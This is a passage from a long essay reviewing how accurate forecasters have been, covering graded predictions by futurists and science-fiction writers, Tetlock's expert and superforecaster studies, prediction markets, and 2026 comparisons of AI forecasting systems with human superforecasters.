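This is a much easier test than the one Fye and colleagues used. A system that appeared in 2001 counted as a success for 2020, although under the 30 per cent rule it would have been far too early. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to assess, and combined similar forecasts from different sources. Their list includes opposite predictions, so some were bound to be right. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution expected no laser weapons on ground vehicles or aircraft, while other sources expected aircraft to carry lasers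 that could destroy an enemy plane.

Kott and Perconti defend their test by arguing that an army's decision to buy a weapon depends on wars and politics, which a technology forecaster should not have to predict. The test is therefore much more useful to a laboratory deciding what to research than to a general, whose soldiers cannot use a prototype that belongs to another country.

They also report that 89 per cent of the statements pointed towards promising research, though almost any sensible remark about an active field would meet that standard. They acknowledge that, as in most of the other studies, they graded only what forecasters had said, so nobody lost marks for failing to mention an important technology that did appear.

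### The internet and the workplace

Omissions are easier to see in a complete description of a future society. *Don't believe the hype* (Weatherburn, 2017) examines two scenarios for 2015 that the British government published in 1998. In one, 40 per cent of workers are self-employed and run small businesses with the help of a "secure mobile videophone". In the other, big corporations own the universities and retrain their staff for life. Neither includes social media or gives much indication that people would use phones for most of what they had done on desktop computers. The first does include "a pervasive culture of monitoring" at work, a description that fits Amazon's warehouses.

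For the Resolution Foundation, a think tank concerned with living standards, the historian Weatherburn studied how digital technology had spread through British shops, warehouses, hotels, restaurants, taxis and care work. His clearest test of a forecast concerns online shopping. In 1998 the consultancy KPMG projected a level of internet sales that Britain reached 14 years late, in 2017, when those sales made up 16 per cent of all retail sales.

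Yet Weatherburn also found that some changes had come earlier than later commentators realised. Staff at the jam maker Chivers Hartley were using portable scanning computers in early 1997, more than a year before Amazon opened in Britain. Customers did not see this, so similar devices looked like a sudden revolution when they attracted attention in the 2010s. The care sector, by contrast, had hardly changed.

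*The real future shock* (2018), an article on the law firm Lewis Silkin's website, draws on Weatherburn's study and concludes that most predictions about the workplace "demonstrably overestimate the speed and scope of change". That may well be true, but Weatherburn did not count how many predictions were right or wrong, and he described his study as far from comprehensive. Project Hindsight's *Metaforecasting* describes his group's later plan to collect and evaluate many kinds of forecasts, which includes a study of how the consumer-goods company Unilever once imagined the future.

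Futurists seldom do such checks. In *How accurate are your forecasts*, Hines (2009) admitted that futurists often have no credible answer when people ask how accurate they are. He tried to provide one by reviewing *2025*, a book of forecasts he had helped write in 1997 for 18 large organisations. The exercise was commendable, but he was assessing his own work 16 years before the forecast period ended.

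### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, paid Arb Research, a small firm, to grade the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. Some readers replied that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, and the economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers had done, leaving aside those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky wanted forecasters who had thought about technology but were famous for something else. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, looked up who they were and chose all three.

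Arb searched the three men's non-fiction for predictions, by computer and by hand, and ignored their novels and stories. Its 475 files contained about a third of the non-fiction, according to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. Arb gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prediction with no existing trend to suggest it. Karnofsky used only predictions about events at least thirty years ahead.

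Asimov got about half of his predictions right, including several that Karnofsky thought detailed and far from obvious. Clarke got a similar share right, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35 per cent right, and several of his correct predictions were things like the absence of time travel. He also predicted both that researchers would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it.

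A later attempt to automate the scoring gives some idea of how much the scores depend on the scorer. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified there and gave seven of those ten the same score. Its scores for the other three were generally harsher. Ten predictions from one article are too few to show which scores were right, but disagreement on three in ten is large compared with the gap between Asimov's and Heinlein's scores.

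### "Fine" or poor?

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record looked "fine", meaning that they had done about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a modest effort. He called them mediocre as a group, but not hopeless, and thought that people who studied the evidence carefully and stated their uncertainty could do better.

Luu, whose strict grading gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, reached a much gloomier conclusion in the same year. He took a sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged everyone in it a poor forecaster. He had been reading predictions by people who wanted to work on the problems humanity would face in 10 to 50 years. Hardly any of them had a track record, so he looked at earlier forecasters to learn which ways of reasoning had worked.

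That conclusion is based on fewer scores than it appears to be. Besides Kurzweil, Luu could calculate a meaningful accuracy rate only for Patrick Dixon, a business speaker (10 per cent), and the physicist Michio Kaku (3 per cent, from roughly the first half of one book). Buckminster Fuller, the social theorist Jacque Fresco and the physicist Gerard O'Neill had made few predictions whose dates had passed, and Luu found none of those correct. O'Neill had expected many space colonies by about 2010. Most predictions by Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were too vague to score, though Luu thought some of Naisbitt's broad themes had held up quite well.

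Luu then looked for better forecasters to compare them with. The software engineer Steve Yegge got 50 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 per cent, mainly by betting against other people's unlikely claims, so his score reflects his choice of bets more than any ability to foresee change. Luu also praised the early leaders of Microsoft for their general picture of the future. He concluded that good forecasters know a subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while bad ones apply one or two big ideas to everything. But he acknowledges that he chose the good forecasters from memory because he already thought their records were decent, so the comparison suggests an explanation without testing it.

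Arb and Luu mostly graded different people, and by different rules. Arb gave a point for a near miss, while Luu required a prediction to be true as written. The Wikipedia list favours people who became known for bold claims about the future. Asimov could be more relaxed about his predictions, because readers did not buy his novels for the accuracy of his newspaper articles.

Karnofsky and Luu can be compared most directly on Kurzweil, whom both assessed. Karnofsky relied on Armstrong's volunteers and placed Kurzweil between mediocre and fine, because his mistakes came with some notable hits. Luu thought Kurzweil kept using a method that had usually failed. Neither disputes that most of the predictions were wrong. Karnofsky was asking whether long-range forecasts deserve any attention at all, and a few difficult successes matter a lot to that question. The many failures matter more when deciding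 whether to believe a particular forecast, which was Luu's concern.

Karnofsky has the stronger case on the narrow question, because Asimov's record is good evidence that people can sometimes foresee surprising things fifty years ahead. But someone reading one of Asimov's articles in 1964 could not have known which half to believe, and "fine" is a generous description of Heinlein's record. Luu's scores are a good reason to distrust confident bestsellers about the future, but they cover too few authors to condemn futurists in general.

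### Patterns across the studies

| Study | What it graded | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from *The Year 2000* | 33 | Average mark of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | The same collection | 11 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
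| Mullins | 435 forecasts in six fields | 10 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | About 20–30 | A working system by 2020, with part marks | 76% |
| Arb Research | Non-fiction by three novelists | 30 or more | Clearly right, with a point for near misses | About 35–50% |
| Luu | Three futurists with enough predictions to score | Various | True as written | 3–10% |

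Forecasters have done better with information technology than with other machines. Kott and Perconti's scientists gave an average mark of 0.87 to forecasts about sensing, communications, command and electronic warfare, and 0.65 to forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection. A gap that large is unlikely to be luck, and it matches what Albright found with different judges and a different list. But the two studies are not entirely independent, because forecasters in 1967 and in the 1990s both benefited from the same long fall in the cost of computing. The next generation may not have such a convenient trend to follow.

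Population is also relatively easy to forecast, because everyone who would be forty in 2000 was already alive in 1960, and 41 per cent of Mullins's population forecasts were right. The economy was the hardest of her six fields, with 17 of 91 forecasts right. This fits the poor record of business forecasters, but nine in ten of the economic forecasts came from scenarios or models, so the low score may be partly due to the method.

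Mullins found that people who extended trends did best, while Luu blames the same habit for many of the worst predictions. Dixon noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have many of them by 2005. Toffler pointed to the rapid increase in travel speeds shortly before they stopped rising. The trends in Mullins's study were mostly measured ones, such as the growth of cities, and official bodies projected them for a few decades. Toffler and Kurzweil expected growth to keep accelerating, and they paid less attention to what was causing it or what might end it.

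The studies only partly support the idea that accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead. Fye and colleagues found a sharp drop after ten years. Mullins found almost no difference between forecasts of exactly ten years (34 per cent right), 11 to 20 years (33 per cent) and more than 20 years (36 per cent). These findings could both be correct if most of the loss in accuracy comes in the first decade, since Mullins had no forecasts shorter than ten years. The 30 per cent rule also hides some of the decline, because it allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine. An equal share of hits therefore means that the longer forecasts were less precise.

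The studies agree more about feasibility and timing. Across all the methods Mullins assessed, 152 forecasts came true on time, 84 came true too early or too late, and 186 had not come true at all, so bad timing explains fewer than a third of the failures. For events that did happen, forecasters were about as likely to have named a date that was too late as one that was too early, which is evidence against the common belief that they always predict things too soon. KPMG's projection for online shopping was premature, but an investor in 1964 would have lost more money on the inventions that never came.

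Many futurists believe that machines are easier to predict than their effects on society. The British scenarios for 2015 fit this idea, since their writers foresaw better video calls but not what people would do with them. So does Luu's account of Fresco, who in 1969 expected people in the twenty-first century to apply the scientific method to every part of their lives. But none of these studies tests the idea properly, because statements about social change are usually the first that graders discard as too vague. Kott and Perconti could have tested it. They considered some of their sources' many forecasts about how armies would fight in 2020 "exceptionally prescient", but graded only the forecasts about technology.

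## Forecasting tournaments and the scored forecaster

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, wrote his own forecasting questions, whereas the people who graded Kahn and Asimov could use only the predictions those men had written. From the 1980s he asked hundreds of experts for probabilities on events that he could later check, and their scores damaged the reputation of experts in general. His later work produced a new kind of expert, someone with no particular post or degree whom clients consult because of a good forecasting score.

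### Tetlock's study of political experts

Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) says Tetlock began the study because he was puzzled that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. According to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*, Tetlock followed 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism, and by 2003 he had analysed more than 82,000 predictions. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

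In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner put the total at about 28,000. Both figures are probably right, because counting ratings gives three times as many predictions as counting questions. Each question had three possible answers, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, and the experts rated the chances of each from 0 to 10. For example, a question might offer economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent.

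The average expert did slightly better than random guessing. A simple rule that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models beat everyone.

Many reviewers reported that experts were no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which revisits the study's longest forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues deny that the book showed this, though they confirm that experts struggled to outdo people from other fields. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the test was harsh, as Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so a random guesser could not give an absurd one, such as growth of a million per cent. This is a fair defence of the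 experts against the chimpanzee comparison, but not against the simple rule, which did better than they did on the same questions.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock found that his experts fell roughly into two groups, and he named them after a line of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one analytical tool to everything and often called events certain or impossible, while foxes drew on many sources and often said "maybe". In Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock write that the hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing would have, while the foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule too, though not by much. Political views, qualifications and access to secret information made no such difference.

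Well-informed people can score worse than a random guesser because the Brier score penalizes false certainty. With three possible answers, a guesser who gives each one chance in three scores 0.22, averaged over the answers. A pundit who is always certain scores 0 when right and 0.67 when wrong, so must be right two-thirds of the time to match the guesser. A pundit who was right half the time would know much more than the guesser but still get a worse score, 0.33. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that serious overconfidence was the book's main finding.

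In 2022, Luu drew much the same contrast between good and bad futurists as Tetlock had, but he picked his good forecasters from memory, whereas Tetlock had measured his forecasters' accuracy.

### A contest for the intelligence agencies

In 2002 the American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The error gave them a reason to find out which ways of forecasting work. From 2011 to 2015 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams competed at first, all answering the same questions about world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a given date. Most questions closed within a year, and the teams submitted new probabilities every day.

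Tetlock led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others. They recruited more than 2,000 volunteers through blogs, professional societies and word of mouth, and randomly assigned them to different ways of working. This let them identify what improved a forecast, which nobody could have learned by grading the predictions in old books.

They tried four things:

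1. They trained some volunteers for about an hour, teaching them to start from base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Over a year, this improved accuracy by about 10 per cent.
2. They put some volunteers in online teams, whose members shared information and criticised one another's reasoning. After the first year, team members were about 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone.
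3. At the end of each year, they took the most accurate 2 per cent or so, called them superforecasters and grouped them in teams of about a dozen.
4. They combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to people who had good records and who updated often.

About 70 per cent of the superforecasters kept their rank the next year. If they had only been lucky, as a few people in any crowd of thousands will be, most would have lost it. As a group they also increased their lead over the other forecasters, though by then they had better teammates. Few held jobs related to world politics. One of them, Bill Flack, had retired from the US Department of Agriculture in Nebraska.

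After averaging the forecasts, the project's statisticians pushed the result away from 50 per cent. One common formula turns an average *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ),

so that with *a* = 2 an average of 70 per cent becomes 84. This looks like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. As Tetlock and colleagues explain, a plain average works well when people know the same things and differ only through random error. When each person knows something different, it is too timid. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and five people each find a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70 per cent. Somebody who had all five pieces would multiply the odds, (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1, and say nearly 99 per cent. The average would still be 70. Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so the best answer is somewhere in between.

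The Good Judgment Project beat IARPA's control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

### Did amateurs beat the analysts?

The publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) advertised methods that let amateurs "outperform even professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data". People who repeat this claim usually say the amateurs were 30 per cent better, a figure the columnist David Ignatius published in *The Washington Post* in 2013.

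Such figures come from a narrow comparison. The intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network, where analysts traded contracts on some of IARPA's questions. In such a market, a contract pays a fixed sum, say a dollar, if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders give it about a 60 per cent chance. In 2015 Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the market's prices with the Good Judgment Project's best combined forecast and found the forecast more accurate by roughly a third.

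Arb Research, the firm that graded Asimov and Clarke, reviewed this evidence in 2022 and objected that the two sides had combined their forecasts differently. The project used its weighted, sharpened average, while the analysts used a thinly traded market, and thin trading makes a market less accurate. When the project's own volunteers traded in a similar market, they did about as well as the analysts had. Much of the difference therefore seems to have come from the method of combining forecasts, and nobody had compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

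Analysts' reports are even harder to score, because they are full of phrases like "likely" and "we cannot rule out". Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) had readers turn such phrases into probabilities, and found the classified prediction market more accurate than the reports. David Mandel, a Canadian government psychologist, replied that it was too soon to tell, because the probabilities were the readers' guesses at what the analysts had meant. Mandel had earlier scored more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts who did state probabilities, and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious.

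The tournament showed that a well-managed crowd of amateurs reading public news could at least match professionals who had access to classified information. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that a superforecaster beats an analyst by 30 per cent.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

IARPA's short-term questions didn't show how well people can forecast over the longer periods that futurists deal with. Tetlock had also asked some longer-term questions in 1988 and 1997, and those that looked up to 25 years ahead could all be scored by 2022. They were about subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters what Tetlock and colleagues call "a sporting chance". Forecasters estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders.

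Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened on the subjects where specialists had shown no advantage over shorter periods. These results are encouraging evidence that some knowledge stays useful for decades. Comparing specialists with generalists was a sensible test, since anyone could see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build a bomb.

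But the specialists' lead was fragile. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. They also list the study's weaknesses, including small samples, a crude definition of expertise and too little time for participants to think.

Long forecasts require arithmetic that many people get wrong. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

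1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ.

A 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war comes to 63.4 per cent over a century. People mistakenly get 100 per cent if they add up the annual risks, or 1 per cent if they reuse the annual figure. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and those answers can't all be scored until 2097.

### What superforecasters expected from AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, brought superforecasters and specialists together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants answered 172 questions on threats to humanity, from pandemics and nuclear war to AI, and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the questions, including several on AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*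 gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, all on how well AI would do in tests or competitions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
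| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The four misses amount to one mistake, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have missed all four results. But AI was the subject on which people most wanted their advice.

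The specialists made the opposite mistake about green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million from the specialists and 0.32 million from the superforecasters. In all these cases the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

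Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, just as Tetlock's experts had failed to beat a simple rule in 2005. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, and it probably beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

The organisers had also hoped that short-term scores would show whose view of the distant future to trust. In the 2022 forecasts, people with good scores were no more or less worried about human extinction than people with bad ones. A superforecaster's record is a good reason to trust their forecast of next year's election, but so far it does little to help choose between two people who disagree about 2100.

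### Why a good record did not bring adoption

During the Second World War, the statistician Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, told his superiors that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. According to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, the reply was that the commanding general knew this, but "he needs them for planning purposes".

The intelligence agencies treated the tournament's results in a similar way. They had paid for the research, the results were good, and they had a working classified prediction market of their own. Yet they never made crowd forecasts a regular part of their reports to policymakers, and they closed the market in 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed national security professionals to find out why, and published the results in *Intelligence and National Security*.

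Bureaucratic politics was one obstacle. An agency's written assessment carries the authority of the office that produced it, and a market price can contradict it where every colleague with access can see. Policymakers also showed little interest in probabilities, and many officials did not know what the platforms could do. These obstacles had little to do with accuracy, so a better score would not have removed them. Nobody mentioned scores when the government abolished the Strategic Futures Group five years later.

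Policymakers had reasons beyond stubbornness for their indifference. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), himself a forecaster, writes that decision makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome because they need to know why it is likely and what would make it less so. A minister who hears that a coup has a 15 per cent chance still has to decide what to do about it, and a traditional analyst's report at least discusses the causes. The tournaments' designers had also chosen questions that were easy to score, which are not always the ones officials ask.

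The British government was more receptive, and in 2020 it opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, to civil servants. Superforecasters also found private customers through Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project. Their forecasts were accurate, and some of them made a living from forecasting, but they had much less success in influencing the agencies that had discovered them.

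### A million market prices

Prediction markets did not need the agencies' approval, because the public was willing to bet. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that these markets, once a pastime that few people had heard of, became a business worth billions of dollars in 2026.

The largest test of their prices, *The knowability of the future* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026), covers about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and in twelve domains, over periods ranging from hours to years. The prices were well calibrated, even early in a contract's life, when traders had little information. Events priced at 30 per cent, for example, happened about 30 per cent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) adds that forecasts in some very important areas were systematically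 too high or too low.

A trustworthy forecast must be well calibrated, but good calibration is not much evidence of skill. If John Finley had given every district a 1.8 per cent chance of a tornado every time, he would have been perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts would have been useless. A million contracts also amount to fewer than a million independent tests, since dozens of them can depend on one election. The study is strong evidence that, on average, people can take market prices roughly at face value, but it does not show how often those prices contain information that the newspapers don't.

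Prediction markets may also owe some of their accuracy to leaks. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement. The same article describes traders who first gave a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship a 19 per cent chance of becoming an official pandemic, and later 5 per cent. The first estimate looks like an overreaction to alarming news.

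Superforecasters may still do better than the markets. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, one of the largest markets. A good part of that small gap comes from Iowa, where the eventual winner had a 52 per cent chance according to the superforecasters and 43 per cent on Polymarket. The company chose the comparison and did the scoring, so the result is only promising.

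### Human and AI forecasters in late 2026

In 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen was much closer. Today's competing systems usually combine several language models with software that makes them search for news, break a question into parts and average multiple attempts.

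In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its running test of AI forecasts. Its post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranks a system from the company Cassi AI first. Harford reports that by October the best AI scored 68.8 on the test's index, compared with 68.9 for a typical superforecaster and 62.8 for an ordinary person. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score, so always saying 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best AI and the typical superforecaster therefore each have a Brier score of about 0.097, and the ordinary person has 0.138.

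Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters' answers date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on today's questions, and it admits that the estimate grows less reliable with time.

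The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The copier line* gives the suspicion some support. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was reliably more accurate. But copying can't fully explain every system's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested a system on 1,610 questions from a popular market. The system did slightly worse than the traders, but an average of its forecasts and the market's did better than the market alone, so it must have added information that the price didn't reflect.

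A contest at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human answers by having ten professional forecasters and bots (automated AI forecasters) answer the same questions in the same season. In the early 2026 contest, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the organisers hid their forecasts from the bots. The organisers took the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combined their forecasts and compared the two teams on 99 questions.

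On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the true answer to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the true answer about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. The average score was roughly −20 in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. A gap that small could easily be chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, but in the spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

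This is the best evidence because the AI systems and human forecasters worked on the same questions at the same time, and the humans could talk to one another. It supports the view that AI matches human forecasters on questions that close within a few months, but there is little evidence yet about longer ones. De Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks it is close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

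AI forecasters share at least one weakness with human forecasters. In summer 2026, the top forecasters of both kinds gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, but AI had solved one by November.

According to the same article, a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars, while an AI system can answer almost at once and take as many follow-up questions as an official has. That might remove some of the obstacles that kept governments from using probabilities, if the systems can handle officials' questions, which are usually about the effects of a decision. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI much worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Its researchers are now testing this ability with *Freeciv*,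 a strategy game that they can replay from the same saved position, changing one decision at a time.

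## What a failed prediction costs a forecaster

The organisers of Metaculus contests score every forecaster, so those who forecast badly fall in the rankings. Most people who forecast for a living are not scored this way, and a bad miss may do them little harm. Harvard's economists stopped publishing their curves after misjudging the Depression, but Roger Babson, who also predicted the recovery far too early, stayed in business.

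### Long delays

Predictions about the distant future are the safest for a forecaster. Someone who describes the world of 2060 collects royalties and lecture fees now and may die before the prediction can be checked. A forecaster can also postpone the predicted date before it arrives. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, as Luu points out, he expected unlimited lifespans by 2029.

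Economists forecast much nearer events, but they keep replacing their forecasts. The French sociologist Olivier Pilmis, in *The Dynamics of Expectations*, notes that the Congressional Budget Office made more than twenty projections of American growth for 2017, up to ten years ahead. He also collected some 32,000 forecasts of growth and inflation from banks, companies and public institutions. A simple model that used only the previous forecast of the same figure explained about 82 per cent of the variation in new forecasts. Forecasters therefore usually correct a large error in small steps, and by the end of the year they have published a figure close to the actual one. A critic has to find the older versions and decide which to count.

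### Vague wording

A forecaster who warns of "serious trouble ahead" has given no date and no measure of trouble, so nobody can show that the warning was wrong. Forecasters can also use probabilities evasively. *A 40% Chance*, a Crossing Wall Street blog post about a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes market gurus who like to give a dramatic event a 40 per cent chance, which lets them claim they foresaw it if it happens and say they never predicted it if it doesn't.

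This works only if nobody adds up the results. Suppose a guru gives a 40 per cent chance to each of twenty disasters, and two of them happen. The guru's Brier score is

(2 × 0.36 + 18 × 0.16) ÷ 20 = 0.18,

twice as bad as the 0.09 of someone who said 10 per cent every time. But somebody has to have written down all twenty forecasts.

### The hits that people remember

Audiences seldom keep track of a forecaster's failed predictions. In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini told the International Monetary Fund that America faced a housing bust and a deep recession, and some listeners chuckled. He was right, and Fortune (2023) still mentioned the speech when it reported his latest warnings. Far fewer people remember that in March 2009 he thought the S&P 500 would probably fall to 600 or below, just as the index reached its lowest close, about 677, and began a long recovery.

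In an account on the website of the radio station WBAA (2012), a journalist recalls that once the financial crisis began, it became popular to search the past for gloomy predictions that had come true. He had heard one himself from the economist Richard Wolff days before Lehman Brothers failed, but he didn't bother to check it with other economists because Wolff was a Marxist.

Anyone who starts from a disaster and looks for a person who predicted it will always find one. In 2010 Paul, an octopus in a German aquarium, picked the winners of eight World Cup matches in a row. Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, puts the odds of doing that by luck at one in 256, so among a thousand pundits tossing coins, about four would manage it. He expects a human with Paul's record would have got book deals and speaking engagements. Luu found that poor forecasters often pick a few of their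 own old predictions that sound right and use them to sell new ones.

### Can a correct forecast be a sign of poor judgement?

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, management scholars Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event may be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to striking news predict them often and are sometimes right.

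A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that a crash comes in five years out of every hundred.

| Over 100 years | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted | 2 | 40 |
| Correct warnings | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 1 | 37 |
| Crashes missed | 4 | 2 |
| Years wrong | 5 | 39 |

If there are fifty forecasters of each kind, on average ten careful ones and thirty excitable ones will have predicted any given crash. An investor who picks one of these forty at random has a three in four chance of getting an excitable one, whose crash warnings are wrong 37 times out of 40. Looking only at crash years misleads the investor further, because excitable forecasters do have the better record in those years. Statisticians have shown that scoring only the extreme cases can discredit even the best forecaster available.

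The result depends on what share of crashes the careful forecasters can predict. If they could predict four out of five, a correct warning would be a mildly good sign.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on interest rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation and had the most accurate forecasts in the last period. He credited a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

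According to a hostile review on the investment blog Daily Speculations, the survey data ran from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and an outcome counted as extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who predicted more extreme outcomes tended to have larger average errors, with a correlation of 0.53. The reviewer objects that the period is short and that the correlation is partly built into the method.

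The objection about the method is valid but limited. Anyone who often strays from the average forecast will correctly predict more extremes and also miss by more in ordinary times. This is the mechanism Denrell and Fang describe, and a forecaster with real foresight would have strayed mostly at the right times. The short period is a more serious weakness, since three years of interest rates and inflation may contain only a few separate surprises.

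Bold forecasts may also be deliberate. Denrell says he chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which studied the same panel, cites research suggesting that forecasters may have reasons to be more extreme than accuracy would justify. According to Houck's *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal’s Panel*, one such study, by Owen Lamont, found that forecasters often moved further from the consensus as they became older and more established. If some of them were seeking attention, "poor judgement" is the wrong description, though a client who follows their advice loses just as much money.

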